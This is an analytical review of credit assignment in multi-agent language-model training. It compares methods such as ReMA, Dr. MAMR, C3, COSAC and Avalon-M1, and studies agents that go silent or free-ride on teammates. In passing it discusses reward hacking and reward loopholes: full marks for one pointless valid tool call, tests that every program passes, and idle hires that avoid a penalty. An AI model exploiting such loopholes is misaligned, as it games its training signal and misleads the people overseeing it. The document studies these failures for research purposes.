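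| 3 of 4 short, 1 of 4 long | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 of 4 short, 3 of 4 long | −1.0 | +0.4 |

If short and long rollouts succeed equally often, the division favors neither on average. It makes each turn of a short rollout count for more, whether the result is good or bad. Silence would therefore spread only if lazy rollouts succeeded more often than others on the same problems. This could happen early in training, when an unskilled solver might cause a planner to fail on problems it could have solved alone. Zhang and colleagues compared the number of turns in lazy and other rollouts, but not how often each kind succeeded.

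Work on single models suggests that the effect is often small. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias has little impact in GRPO because the contributions of successes and failures roughly balance. The bias becomes important when a method discards more of the updates from failures than from successes, and responses then get shorter. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on successes with training on failures and found the same performance trends after removing the length bias. Both studies concern division by the number of tokens. Division by the number of turns could matter more because a rollout has far fewer turns than tokens. ReMA's formula divides by both, so a blank turn has as much total weight as a page of derivation. Dr. MAMR removes only the division by turns.

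### Silence and role reversal without turns

An agent can also stop contributing when dividing by the number of turns plays no role. In another experiment by Wan and colleagues, which had only one exchange, the planner could break the problem into parts, rewrite it, or pass it on without comment. A planner based on Llama-3.2-1B soon passed every problem on to the solver without comment. Wan and colleagues attribute this to penalties for badly formatted output, which an empty plan avoids. If those penalties applied to the planner alone, this was free-riding in the strict sense. A planner based on the larger Llama-3.1-8B varied its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

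The reward can also shift work from one agent to the other. Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner when the solver gave the same answer in repeated attempts, whether or not the answer was right. The planner then tended to put an answer in its plan, despite a penalty for doing so, and the solver started checking the plan instead of carrying it out. A stock phrase announcing that the solver would go through the solution step by step became 30 times as common. The phrase count does not show whether these checks caught any mistakes.

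### Why did the reward collapse?

After about 150 training steps, the ReMA team's reward fell to zero. With a smaller 3B model, it collapsed after only 20 steps, even on an easier set of training problems. Dr. MAMR remained stable in both cases, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to dealing with laziness.

But laziness alone does not explain a reward of zero. If the planner does all the work and the solver copies its answer, the team should still do about as well as the planner would alone. The reward may have fallen to zero because the solver also gave a blank response on the final turn, when it has to state the answer. Training would discourage this as long as some rollouts in a group succeeded. Once they all failed, GRPO would have no signal to recover from.

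Training can also collapse when there is no teammate to rely on. In *Variance Reduction for Long-Horizon LLM-RL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a single Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems over several turns with tools, and training collapsed under several methods as gradient size surged. Feng and colleagues show that, in teams, using one baseline for agents with different typical rewards can cause such surges. Either problem could have affected ReMA. Its collapse was also avoidable, since Wan and colleagues trained their team for 500 steps with the right limits on turns and saw accuracy rise steadily.

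Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every ReMA turn with a separate model that rates steps in mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. Their printed formula suggests another explanation, because it adds the score to r rather than to the advantage. To keep the model from changing too fast, GRPO stops learning from a turn in a successful rollout once r goes slightly above 1, but it has no such upper limit for failed rollouts. A high score would put a turn past the limit immediately, so the model would learn from that turn only when the team failed. If their program followed the formula, the experiment did not test rewards for good steps.

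### The three changes in Dr. MAMR

The first change is to stop dividing by the number of turns. Each turn then has the full weight of the advantage, so a five-turn rollout has 2.5 times the total weight of a two-turn one.

The second is to reward influence. The test that blocks attention measures the influence of one message in one rollout, so the result may depend on the exact wording or on what came next. Zhang and colleagues therefore average over messages with similar meaning. A small model turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its content, and messages whose lists are nearly parallel (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9) form a group. For each message, the program calculates how likely the model was to write the next message with and without this one in its context, then averages the results over the group. Zhang and colleagues call the measure "Shapley-inspired",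 after a method that averages an agent's contribution over all possible teams, although theirs averages over similar messages.

The formula for this measure appears to have the wrong sign. The preprint defines influence as

log(probability without the message) − log(probability with it)

If removing a message lowers the probability of the next one from 0.4 to 0.1, its influence is log 0.1 − log 0.4, or about −1.4. A message that the next agent ignores scores 0. The program rescales these scores and adds them to the advantage with a weight of +0.1, which the appendix repeats. The described rescaling does not reverse their order, so anyone who used the printed formula would train agents to be lazy by rewarding messages that make no difference. The mistake is probably in the paper and not in the program, because the solver's influence rose under Dr. MAMR and removing the influence term lowered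 performance.

The third change addresses the risk that a solver that writes more may be misled by its own earlier mistakes. Zhang and colleagues first tested for this problem by adding an instruction that let ReMA's solver discard its earlier work. Without further training, scores rose by about eight percentage points on AMC23 and OlympiadBench, although on AMC23 that is only about three problems. They then introduced a restart marker, which tells the solver to set aside its previous messages, gather the planner's instructions and begin again. The model rarely restarted by itself, so they fine-tuned it on conversations in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart.

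The reward for a restart depends on how the probability of the final answer changes when the program hides the solver's work from before the restart. The solver earns +1 if hiding the work makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong answer less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases. This reward also has a weight of 0.1. If the probability of a correct final answer is 0.3 with the old work visible and 0.6 with it hidden, the restart earns +1 because the old work made a correct answer less likely. A rise from 0.300 to 0.301 would also earn +1, since the reward ignores the size of the change.

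The paper's example of recovering from a mistake by restarting is unconvincing, because the restart corrects nothing. The problem asks for the area of a quadrilateral whose corners are the points where two parabolas meet a circle. The solver finds all four points correctly on its first turn, then restarts on its second and lists the same four points again. The planner then calculates the area, 4√3, and the solver repeats it. Zhang and colleagues call this same behaviour lazy in the ELLIPSE example.

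### How much better was the repaired team?

Zhang and colleagues compared Dr. MAMR with ReMA and with a single model trained by ordinary GRPO. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | Untrained (%) | Single model with GRPO (%) | ReMA (%) | Dr. MAMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.6 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 50.2 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
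| 14B | 55.4 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Dr. MAMR has the best average at every model size, which is stronger evidence than any single result. However, the averages give AIME24, which has only 30 problems, as much weight as much larger benchmarks. The 14B team's lead over the single model on AIME24, 26.7% to 16.7%, is a difference of three problems. Its 8.8-point lead on OlympiadBench is less likely to be due to chance. The single 14B model did slightly better than the team on MATH500 and GSM8K.

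The baseline scores are also less reliable than they look. If the 7B ReMA scores came from the earlier paper, ReMA was trained on a different set of problems from Dr. MAMR, which could account for part of the difference. The single 7B model's score of 75.5% on MATH500 equals 377.5 problems out of 500, so it cannot come from one pass through the test.

The ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues removed one change at a time from the 7B team, avoid some of these difficulties.

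| Version | AIME24 (%) | AMC23 (%) | Gaokao2023en (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Still dividing by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No reward for influence | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |
| Single model with GRPO | 16.7 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 48.6 |

Every removal lowered every score. Removing either of the first two changes left the team no better than the single model on any of these four benchmarks, so its advantage seems to depend on both. But the paper reports only one score per benchmark for each version, and the differences on AIME24 are one or two problems. Training results can also vary by chance, and repeating the runs would show how much of each drop was due to the removal.

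The ablation supports removing the division by turns in this system, but it does not establish why that helps. Removing the division gives long rollouts more weight in the update, so the team might improve because it learns more from long conversations, even if the division never encouraged silence.

### Does influence mean useful work?

A message can be influential and still do harm. In the ELLIPSE example, the solver copied the planner's wrong total, so that total probably had a strong effect on the solver's last message. A reward for influence would encourage the planner to write such messages, although the penalty for a wrong answer would discourage them.

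Useful work can also have little influence on the next message. If the solver confirms a correct calculation, the planner may continue as it would have without the check. The check is still useful because it might have found a mistake on another problem. A result may also become important only several turns later, beyond the period the test measures.

Pernot and Retault, in *Drowning in Routine*, distinguish turns that change a team's expected reward from routine turns that are necessary but do not affect it. Under their assumptions, the benefit of giving each turn its own credit grows as 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that affect the reward. If that share falls to a quarter, the benefit doubles. This supports replacing ReMA's flat credit with per-turn credit based on the reward. Influence on the next message is not a reliable substitute, since a routine turn can completely change what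 the next agent writes without changing the team's chance of success.

The influence measurements are therefore good evidence that ReMA's planner came to take less account of what the solver wrote, which is a narrower claim than the one Zhang and colleagues make. Only reruns without the solver's messages could show whether its work affected the result. Removing the blank reply in the ELLIPSE example would probably leave the answer at 2,520, but removing the solver's count of the letters in the Dr. MAMR version might well make the right answer wrong.

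## Can each agent be rewarded for what it added?

Rerunning a team without one agent's message can also provide a reward for that agent. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described such *difference rewards* in 2001. For agent i,

D_i = R(whole team) − R(team without agent i)

where R is the team reward. The table applies difference rewards to the four rollouts of the solver and checker that illustrated flat credit. In rollout 4, the solver had the right answer until the checker objected.

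| Rollout | What the checker wrote | Team reward | Reward without the message | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A blank message; the solver was right anyway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A correct objection, which the solver used | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | A correct objection, which the solver ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A mistaken objection, which the solver accepted | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The blank message, which flat credit reinforced, now gets zero reward, and only the message that helped gets a positive reward. This works because both reward columns start from the same first attempt by the solver, so comparing them removes the effect of whether that attempt happened to be right.

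However, difference rewards do not change which actions benefit an agent. In the earlier example of a hint that raises success from 70% to 80%, the helper gains 0.10 by hinting under either scheme, because the subtracted 0.70 is the same whatever the helper does. A private penalty of 0.15 per hint would still deter it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves that subtracting a quantity that does not depend on an agent's own action leaves the agent's average update unchanged and affects only the noise. Difference rewards can therefore help an agent that is lazy because its training signal is noisy, but they do not stop an agent from free-riding to avoid a penalty.

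### When agents' work overlaps

Difference rewards give odd totals when agents can replace each other or depend on each other. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, always divides up exactly what the team achieved. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average improvement in the team's result when it joins:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

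The sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i. Here n is the number of agents, and v(S) is the reward S earns without the other agents. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S joined before i.

| Case | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both | Difference reward for each | Shapley value for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

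If either agent alone can earn the team's reward of 1, removing one changes nothing, so each agent's difference reward is 0. If both are needed, removing either one loses the whole reward, so each difference reward is 1. Each agent's Shapley value is ½ in both cases, because it averages what the agent adds when it joins first and when it joins second. An agent adds 1 only by joining first when either suffices, and only by joining second when both are needed.

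The Shapley division can create worse incentives than difference rewards, although it looks fairer. Suppose either agent can earn the team's reward of 1 alone, and working takes effort equivalent to 0.3 of reward. Only one agent should work. Difference rewards allow this, because an agent whose partner is already working gains nothing by joining in. Under the Shapley division it gains ½, which exceeds the 0.3 of effort, so both agents work and their total effort is 0.6 when 0.3 would be enough.

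Shapley values can also discourage useful work. In the 70/80 example, the helper's value is 0.05, because it joins before the solver in half the orderings, and a hint adds nothing then. If giving a hint lowers the helper's reward by 0.07, the helper scores higher by withholding it, even though the hint adds 0.10 to the team's result.

An exact calculation also needs the result for every possible group of agents, 8 for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Removing one agent at a time from a team of ten needs only 11 results. *Agent That Matters* compared the two approaches on MetaGPT, a set of prompted models playing roles in a software company, and reports that removing one agent at a time was a reliable substitute for the exact calculation in teams with a hierarchy. The product manager was indispensable, while the quality-assurance engineer added little or did harm. Developers can use such measurements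 without training any weights. *HiveMind*, for example, uses Shapley values to find weak agents and rewrites their instructions.

### What does it mean for an agent to be absent?

The next agent in a conversation has to read something, so a developer must decide what replaces the missing message. One option is to delete it. Another is to insert a default, such as a fixed placeholder or the output of an older, frozen model. The third is to *resample*, which means asking the same agent to write the message again. Resampling leads to a *counterfactual baseline*:

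A_i = Q(context, message) − average of Q(context, alternative message)

Q is the expected team reward, and the average covers the messages the agent might have written, weighted by their probability. COMA, a 2018 method for agents with a small set of possible moves, learned to predict Q and averaged over every move. A language model has too many possible messages to list, so methods for language models have to sample a few.

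A message's credit depends on whether it is compared with deletion or resampling. Suppose the team succeeds 80% of the time when the helper sends a useful hint and 70% when it sends a blank message. If the helper sends hints 80% of the time and blanks otherwise, the team succeeds 78% of the time on average. Compared with deletion, a hint is worth +0.10 and a blank 0. Compared with resampling, they are worth +0.02 and −0.08. The gap is 0.10 in both cases, so training favours hints over blanks equally. But only deletion can identify a lazy agent, because resampling gives a credit of 0 both to an agent that always sends equally good hints and to one that always sends blanks.

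Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that deletion shifts the credit of every alternative message at one point in the conversation by the same amount. The shift is harmless when comparing one agent's possible messages, but it can mislead a developer who compares different agents, and more rollouts do not remove it. In a test on 150 problems with an untrained team of three, they found no detectable difference in results between deleting the first agent's message and replacing it with a fixed placeholder.

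Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a way to simulate the team with any of its agents removed, though they have not tested it. A program replays the recorded conversation up to the removed agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the removed agent's turns are left empty or filled by a frozen model. After a success, Shapley values divide the reward among the agents, and a judge model divides each agent's share among its messages. A failed run has no reward to divide, so the method looks for the first error. It penalizes harmful steps but rewards later attempts to repair them.

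The choice of stand-in also affects Shapley values, which add up to the team's reward minus what a team made up entirely of stand-ins would earn. Silent stand-ins would earn 0, but frozen models might solve the problem, which would leave less credit to divide among the agents.

### C3: rerunning the team from a saved point

Chen and colleagues' method, C3, estimates a counterfactual baseline by running the alternatives. The program saves the conversation just before an agent writes, and the agent then writes several alternative messages from that point. For each message, the rest of the team finishes the task several times, and the program averages the rewards. A message's advantage is its average reward minus the mean for the other messages. If the solver succeeds in three of four attempts with one plan and one of four with another, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the advantages are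 +0.5 and −0.5.

Chen and colleagues call this credit exact, meaning right on average. This holds if the saved record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and the choice of who acts. If something random is missing from the record, the program can draw it again from the same distribution, which adds noise but no systematic error. The guarantee fails if the team depends on something the program can neither restore nor redraw. For example, restoring the text of the conversation does not bring back a file that an agent has deleted.

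Exact credit can still be imprecise. With n alternatives and B reruns shared equally among them, the variance of one advantage due to chance is

σ² n² / (B(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the reward for a given message. Eight reruns are therefore no better at detecting the value of a hint than the eight ordinary rollouts in the earlier example.

On an untrained two-agent team, C3 ranked alternative plans much more accurately than a learned *critic*, a model that predicts how valuable each message is. Chen and colleagues had each method rank four plans and compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 reruns per plan. C3, using four reruns per plan, reached a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement), while the critic reached 0.29. Two separate 16-rerun references agreed with each other at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the limit of what the test could detect.

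The rankings became less reliable in most of the longer workflows. Chen and colleagues split the reruns of each opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order.

| Untrained team | Agreement between the halves |
|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 |
| A planner, two parallel solvers and an integrator | 0.28 |
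| Chain of three agents | 0.16 |
| Chain of five agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten agents | 0.01 |

This happens mainly because the opening message matters less in longer chains. The variance in the true value of the alternatives fell from 0.077 in the two-agent chain to 0.003 in the ten-agent chain, while the noise roughly doubled. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so the alternatives differ little in value.

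Chen and colleagues trained a planner and a solver, both based on Qwen3-4B. They compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and with MAGRPO, which gives both agents the same score. All three methods used eight complete rollouts per problem, but C3 needed fewer messages because it reused plans. It generated two plans and four solutions to each, for a total of 10 messages, while eight separate conversations need 16.

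| Method | MATH500, 512-token messages (%) | MATH500, 2,048-token messages (%) | Training tokens, 2,048-token setting (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 88.5 | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 191.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 213.6 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 120.0 |

C3's 8.3-point lead over MAGRPO with short messages is an average over five training runs per method, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But the lead shrinks to half a point with longer messages, and the untrained team with long messages beats every trained team with short ones. C3 may therefore mainly have been better at teaching the agents to fit a solution into 512 tokens. It kept a larger lead on AMC23 (81.1% against 76.9%), although the long-message results come from one trained model per method. MAGRPO's scores here are from before its training collapsed.

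These results cover accuracy and cost. Chen and colleagues also measured how much the first agent's message affected the final answer, but only in the untrained team, so their experiments do not show whether C3 prevents an agent from becoming lazy.

### CCPO: a cheaper comparison for each role

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* (CCPO) trains a thinker that writes out some reasoning and a solver that gives the answer. The thinker's reward is the team's reward minus the reward the solver earns when it answers alone. The solver's reward can't be computed this way, because without a solver there is no answer. Instead, it combines the team's result with the solver's result alone, and the team's result counts for more if the thinker has been helpful in the past. Each rollout needs one more answer from the solver and one more check, so the models write three messages instead of two.

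One weakness of the thinker's reward in CCPO, at least as the appendix describes it, is that it depends partly on the luck of a separate attempt by the solver alone. In the solver-and-checker table, both outcomes started from the same first attempt. Suppose all four rollouts of a problem succeed, but two of the four solo attempts fail. Subtracting the solo scores from the team scores gives 0, 0, 1 and 1, which become advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training then discourages two of the thinker's messages and reinforces the other two, although all four led to the right answer and the solo attempts used none of them.

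Over many rollouts this luck averages out. But GRPO already subtracts the mean reward for each problem, so the solo attempts give no information about which of the thinker's messages was best. On average, the thinker learns to prefer the same messages as under flat credit, but its updates are noisier. Any benefit from CCPO probably comes from the solver's reward or from giving some problems more weight.

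The MATH500 results are consistent with this. The last column shows the CCPO-trained team with its thinker removed.

| Model | Flat credit (%) | CCPO (%) | CCPO without the thinker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | – |

For Llama and the 7B Qwen model, the CCPO-trained solver did slightly better alone than the whole team trained with flat credit, which suggests that much of the gain came from a better solver. CCPO's lead over flat credit was 5 to 11 problems out of 500, from single runs. Across all the benchmarks, it won 13 of 18 comparisons with GRPO. With another training method, GSPO, it won four, lost three and tied three.

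Removing the thinker is the closest thing to a test for laziness in these experiments. The three teams solved 23, 7 and 8 fewer problems without it, so their thinkers were useful. However, the paper does not report the same test for teams trained with flat credit, whose thinkers may have been just as useful.

### COSAC: predicting what another message would have earned

Rerunning a team is expensive if every result needs a costly evaluation. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, estimate credit from rewards that the team has already collected. Their method is for agents that act in a fixed order, and the credit for agent k is

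A_k = E[R | messages up to and including k's] − E[R | messages before k's]

E[R | …] is the reward the team can expect given what the agents have written so far. C3 estimates the same quantity by running the team to the end. COSAC instead fits a simple model of the reward,

f(a) = φ₁(a₁) + φ₂(a₂) + … + φ_K(a_K)

with one value for each possible action of each agent. These values come from *ridge regression*, a form of linear regression that avoids extreme estimates. The program then has the current agents write imaginary continuations, some after the message that agent k actually wrote and some after alternatives. It scores them all with the fitted model. This takes extra text generation but no extra evaluations.

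An agent's credit has two parts. The direct effect is the value of its action compared with what it usually does. The indirect effect is how much its action changes the expected value of later agents' actions. A plan that scores nothing by itself can still earn the planner credit if it leads the programmer to write better code.

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on a *bandit*, a simple problem in which agents choose among actions with unknown payoffs. Each agent chose one of four actions after seeing the earlier choices. The reward was the sum of individual effects and, in some versions, the effects of particular pairs of actions. Because the researchers had set the payoffs, they could calculate the correct credit exactly and compare the estimates with it.

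With 16 agents and no pair effects, the mean squared error of COSAC's credit was about half that of C3's and one-thirtieth of MAGRPO's. Strong pair effects made COSAC less accurate, but with four agents its error was still 0.92, compared with 1.76 for C3.

More accurate credit improved learning, but by much less than the credit itself improved. The table shows *regret*, the reward the team missed while it learned, averaged over versions with different pair effects and degrees of influence between agents.

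| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |

With ten agents, COSAC's regret was 18% lower than MAGRPO's, and with two it was slightly higher. MAGRPO's shared score got only a little worse as the team grew, which fits with flat credit's success in training some larger language-model teams. C3 did badly because each method could use only a fixed number of reward evaluations, and C3 used many of them on reruns instead of further updates. That limit is reasonable if a human or a robot has to carry out each evaluation. In mathematics, checking an answer takes almost no compute compared with writing one, so the comparison would look better for C3.

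The XOR game shows what happens when the reward model is wrong. Two agents each choose one of four numbers, and the second sees the first's choice. The reward is +1 if both numbers are odd or both are even, and −1 otherwise. If the second agent still chooses at random, the expected reward is 0 whatever the first one picks, so the first agent's correct credit is 0. The second agent's correct credit is +1 if its choice makes both numbers odd or both even, and −1 if it doesn't. A reward model that adds up a separate value for each agent's choice can't represent this game, because the value of an odd number depends on the other agent's number.

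Deshmukh and colleagues therefore added a value for each of the 16 possible pairs of actions. On data held out from the fit, the share of the variation in reward that the model explained rose from 18% to 64%, and the squared error in the second agent's credit fell from 1.74 to 0.64. Regret fell from 0.144 to 0.084. MAGRPO, which gives both agents the same score, had a regret of 0.104, so it did better than the model without pair values. Larger teams need many more of these values. Ten agents with four actions each have 720 pairs, and the model would need still more terms if three agents had to coordinate.

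Language models rarely write the same message twice, so COSAC has to sort messages into categories first. In one experiment, four copies of Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice science questions in turn, and the categories were the answers they chose. Deshmukh and colleagues trained the agents on ten questions, selected because the agents disagreed on them at first. When the reward required agreement on the correct answer, COSAC's average reward over training was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for MAGRPO. When the reward depended only on individual correctness, MAGRPO's final reward was 0.92 and COSAC's was 0.90, a difference within the margin of error.

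In the other experiment, a planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finalizer wrote short Python programs. COSAC grouped their messages by similarity of meaning, and its reward model included pairs. Over ten tasks, COSAC's regret was 61% lower than MAGRPO's, but one task accounted for 81% of the average gain. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so the benefit was mostly faster learning. COSAC also used a learning rate four times its default to compensate for its smaller advantage values, and neither method had been tuned for these tasks. Both experiments compared rewards and did not measure whether any agent was lazy.

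### Adding rewards and changing their scale

C3 and COSAC mainly reduce the noise in credit that is already right on average. Other methods add rewards or change the size of each agent's updates. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains a planner and several workers. Dr. MAS is Feng and colleagues' separate normalization for each agent, and Stronger-MAS is Zhao and colleagues' system for training pairs of agents.

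| Method | What determines an agent's update | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| SHARP | The team reward, a difference reward and a reward for valid tool use | Credit going to the wrong agent |
| Dr. MAS | The team reward, scaled by the agent's own mean and standard deviation | Badly scaled gradients |
| Stronger-MAS | The team reward plus a reward for the agent's own subtask | A team reward that is uninformative about subtasks |

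SHARP is named after Shapley values, but it calculates a worker's credit by removing that worker once from the completed rollout. If two workers could each have done the job alone, both therefore get 0, whereas their Shapley values would be ½. The planner receives a share of its workers' average positive credit, which could encourage fragile plans. This part of its reward is 0 if it gives two workers the same question as a cross-check and both answer correctly, but is as large as possible if it splits the question so that both workers are indispensable. The team reward favours the cross-check only to the extent that it makes the final answer more accurate. The reward for tool use has a similar problem. It is 0 for an agent that uses no tools and otherwise depends on the share of calls that are valid, so a single pointless but valid call earns the maximum.

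On four sets of questions that require searching for information, SHARP averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, a similar system that gives every agent the team reward. Most of the difference came from one set, MuSiQue, on which SHARP scored 50.8% and MATPO 47.0%. SHARP also reduced the proportion of harmful workers from 5.48% to 4.40%. This proportion measures contribution more directly than accuracy does, but it doesn't count lazy workers, whose removal would neither help nor hurt.

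To see the effect of Dr. MAS, suppose that nine of ten rollouts succeed, and that the team calls a repair agent in only two of them, one of which fails. The group has a mean reward of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so ordinary GRPO gives the repair agent an advantage of +0.33 for its success and −3 for its failure. Measured against its own mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.5, the agent gets +1 and −1. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's gradient grows roughly in proportion to

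(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation for agent k, and μ and σ are those of the whole group. For the repair agent this is about 4.6, while separate normalization brings it down to 1. Credit within each rollout is still flat, however. If every agent acts once in every rollout, as in a simple pair of thinker and solver, the agents' means and standard deviations are all the same and Dr. MAS is identical to ordinary GRPO.

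Stronger-MAS gives each agent the reward

r_i = α × (team reward) + (agent i's subtask reward)

with α set to 1. When one agent writes code and the other writes tests, the team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the code passes. The programmer's subtask reward is its own code's pass rate, which is almost the same thing. The tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct solution passes. This discourages wrong tests, but a test that every program passes also gets full marks, even though it will never find a bug.

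The team reward may not correct this, even though useful tests lead to better code, because Stronger-MAS scores the tester's alternatives before the programmer has responded to them. If the code is the same for all the alternatives at that point, so is the team reward, and it cancels out when the method compares them. The tester's updates then depend only on its subtask reward, whatever the value of α. Rewarding the tester for the number of bugs its tests find in faulty programs would be closer to the team's aim, as would scoring the tests by how well the programmer's next version performs.

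Zhao and colleagues' main comparisons keep the rewards the same and change only which messages the method compares with one another, so their results do not show how much the subtask rewards helped or hurt. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, changing which messages were compared raised the success rate of a pair of Qwen3-8B agents from 30% to 96%.

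## Can a team learn to share work from one common reward?

Estimating each agent's contribution takes extra runs, a model of the reward or a separate score for each role. Zarov and colleagues used none of these when they trained the model Avalon-M1-Mini to work in teams of up to nine agents on tasks lasting hours. They gave every agent the same advantage, and the teams still learned to divide their work and check one another's results. This makes Avalon-M1 the main counterexample to the view that teams need per-agent credit. It is weaker evidence that teamwork itself helps, because a single agent that writes as much text scores almost as well.

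Earlier research on game-playing networks had produced a similarly surprising result. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained each agent in StarCraft battles with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that limits how far each update changes an agent's behaviour. These agents matched or outperformed agents trained with leading methods that learn a joint value for the team. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports competitive results for PPO on four sets of cooperative games, including StarCraft, football and the card game Hanabi.

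However, each StarCraft agent learned to predict future reward from what it could see, so its advantage could differ from one moment to the next. Avalon-M1 has no such predictor and applies a single advantage to a whole rollout, which can run to millions of tokens.

### A lead agent and up to eight hires

The lead agent, which Zarov and colleagues call the CEO, reads the task and plans a team. It writes a role for each hire, such as data engineer, chooses the hire's tools and can fire it later. A randomly drawn budget of zero to eight caps the number of hires. In a fifth of rollouts the budget is zero and the CEO works alone. All the agents share one set of weights.

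The agents share files and a message board, and any agent can read a teammate's full record, including its reasoning. An agent can therefore help others without sending a message. It can also pause until a message arrives, so a quiet agent may be waiting for a teammate to finish.

Zarov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples written by another model, GLM-5.2, and then ran 200 reinforcement-learning updates. The tasks came from 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own tools and grader. The tasks included rebuilding well-known programs in another language, writing proofs and betting on sport.

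The team reward is the sum of everything the agents earn. If one agent's work earns 30 points and another's earns 10, the team reward is 40, and the training program compares it with the rewards from 15 other attempts at the same task. Every turn gets the same credit, except that small penalties for malformed or failed tool calls appear to apply to the turn that caused them.

### What makes teammates worth using?

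A shared reward gives agents no reason to work in parallel if one of them could earn the same reward alone. Avalon-M1 gives them a reason by stopping each rollout at a deadline and letting the team keep whatever it has earned by then. This works best when partial progress counts, for instance when the reward depends on how many tests a program passes.

Suppose a task has more tests than anyone can pass in two hours. A single agent that gets 40 tests an hour to pass finishes with 80. A team of three spends the first half hour planning, and then each agent gets only 24 tests an hour to pass because coordinating takes time, but the team still finishes with 108. If the deadline were half an hour, the single agent would have passed 20 tests and the team none. If the task had only 80 tests, both would pass them all within two hours and earn the same reward, although the team would finish sooner.

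The deadline rose from two hours to just over five during training, which gave teams longer to make up the time they spent planning. In a typical update, between 35% and 50% of rollouts reached the deadline. In the others, working faster did not directly increase the reward.

This may be an important difference from ReMA, where the solver fell silent under flat credit. ReMA's planner could solve a whole mathematics problem by itself, and no deadline made its partner's help valuable. In a five-hour software build, the CEO doesn't have time to do the work that an idle team leaves undone.

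Two other parts of the recipe discourage inactivity more crudely. The first is a penalty for hiring too few agents, proportional to the number of unfilled places. It ensures that training includes large teams even before they perform well, but hiring an idle agent avoids the penalty just as well as hiring a busy one. Jha and colleagues make a similar criticism, and their own reward gives no credit for extra agents unless they help the team succeed.

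The second applies in several environments where a team can lose points. If three teams betting on sport earn −10, −5 and 0, the team that placed no bets has the best score, and training would reinforce doing nothing. Zarov and colleagues therefore exclude rollouts that earn no reward. This prevents a whole team from learning to do nothing, but it doesn't stop one member of an active team from idling. They report no training run without the deadline or without the hiring penalty, so the importance of each is unknown.

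### Large batches instead of individual credit

Flat credit can still identify useful work if the program compares enough rollouts. Zarov and colleagues increased the number of rollouts per update from 3,200 (200 groups of 16) to as many as 14,400 (900 groups of 16).

In the earlier example, a hint raises success from 70% to 80%, but in a group of eight rollouts, those with the hint did better only 47% of the time. With 3,200 rollouts, half with the hint, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 percentage points. The 10-point gap is then more than six standard errors, so one update would almost certainly favour the hint.

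That calculation assumes the hint helps equally in every environment. If it helps in only one of the 147, and environments are sampled equally, each update has about 22 relevant rollouts at the start of training and 98 at the end. The gap is then about half a standard error at first and a little over one at the end. Flat credit should therefore be much better at teaching habits that are useful almost everywhere, such as checking work before submitting it, than at teaching skills specific to one kind of task.

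Zarov and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing long episodes, many agents and many environments as an "Uneasy Triangle" because each makes the gradient noisier. Even a batch of 900 groups was smaller than their estimate of the *critical batch size*, roughly the point beyond which larger batches bring little further benefit. They also doubt that the recipe alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

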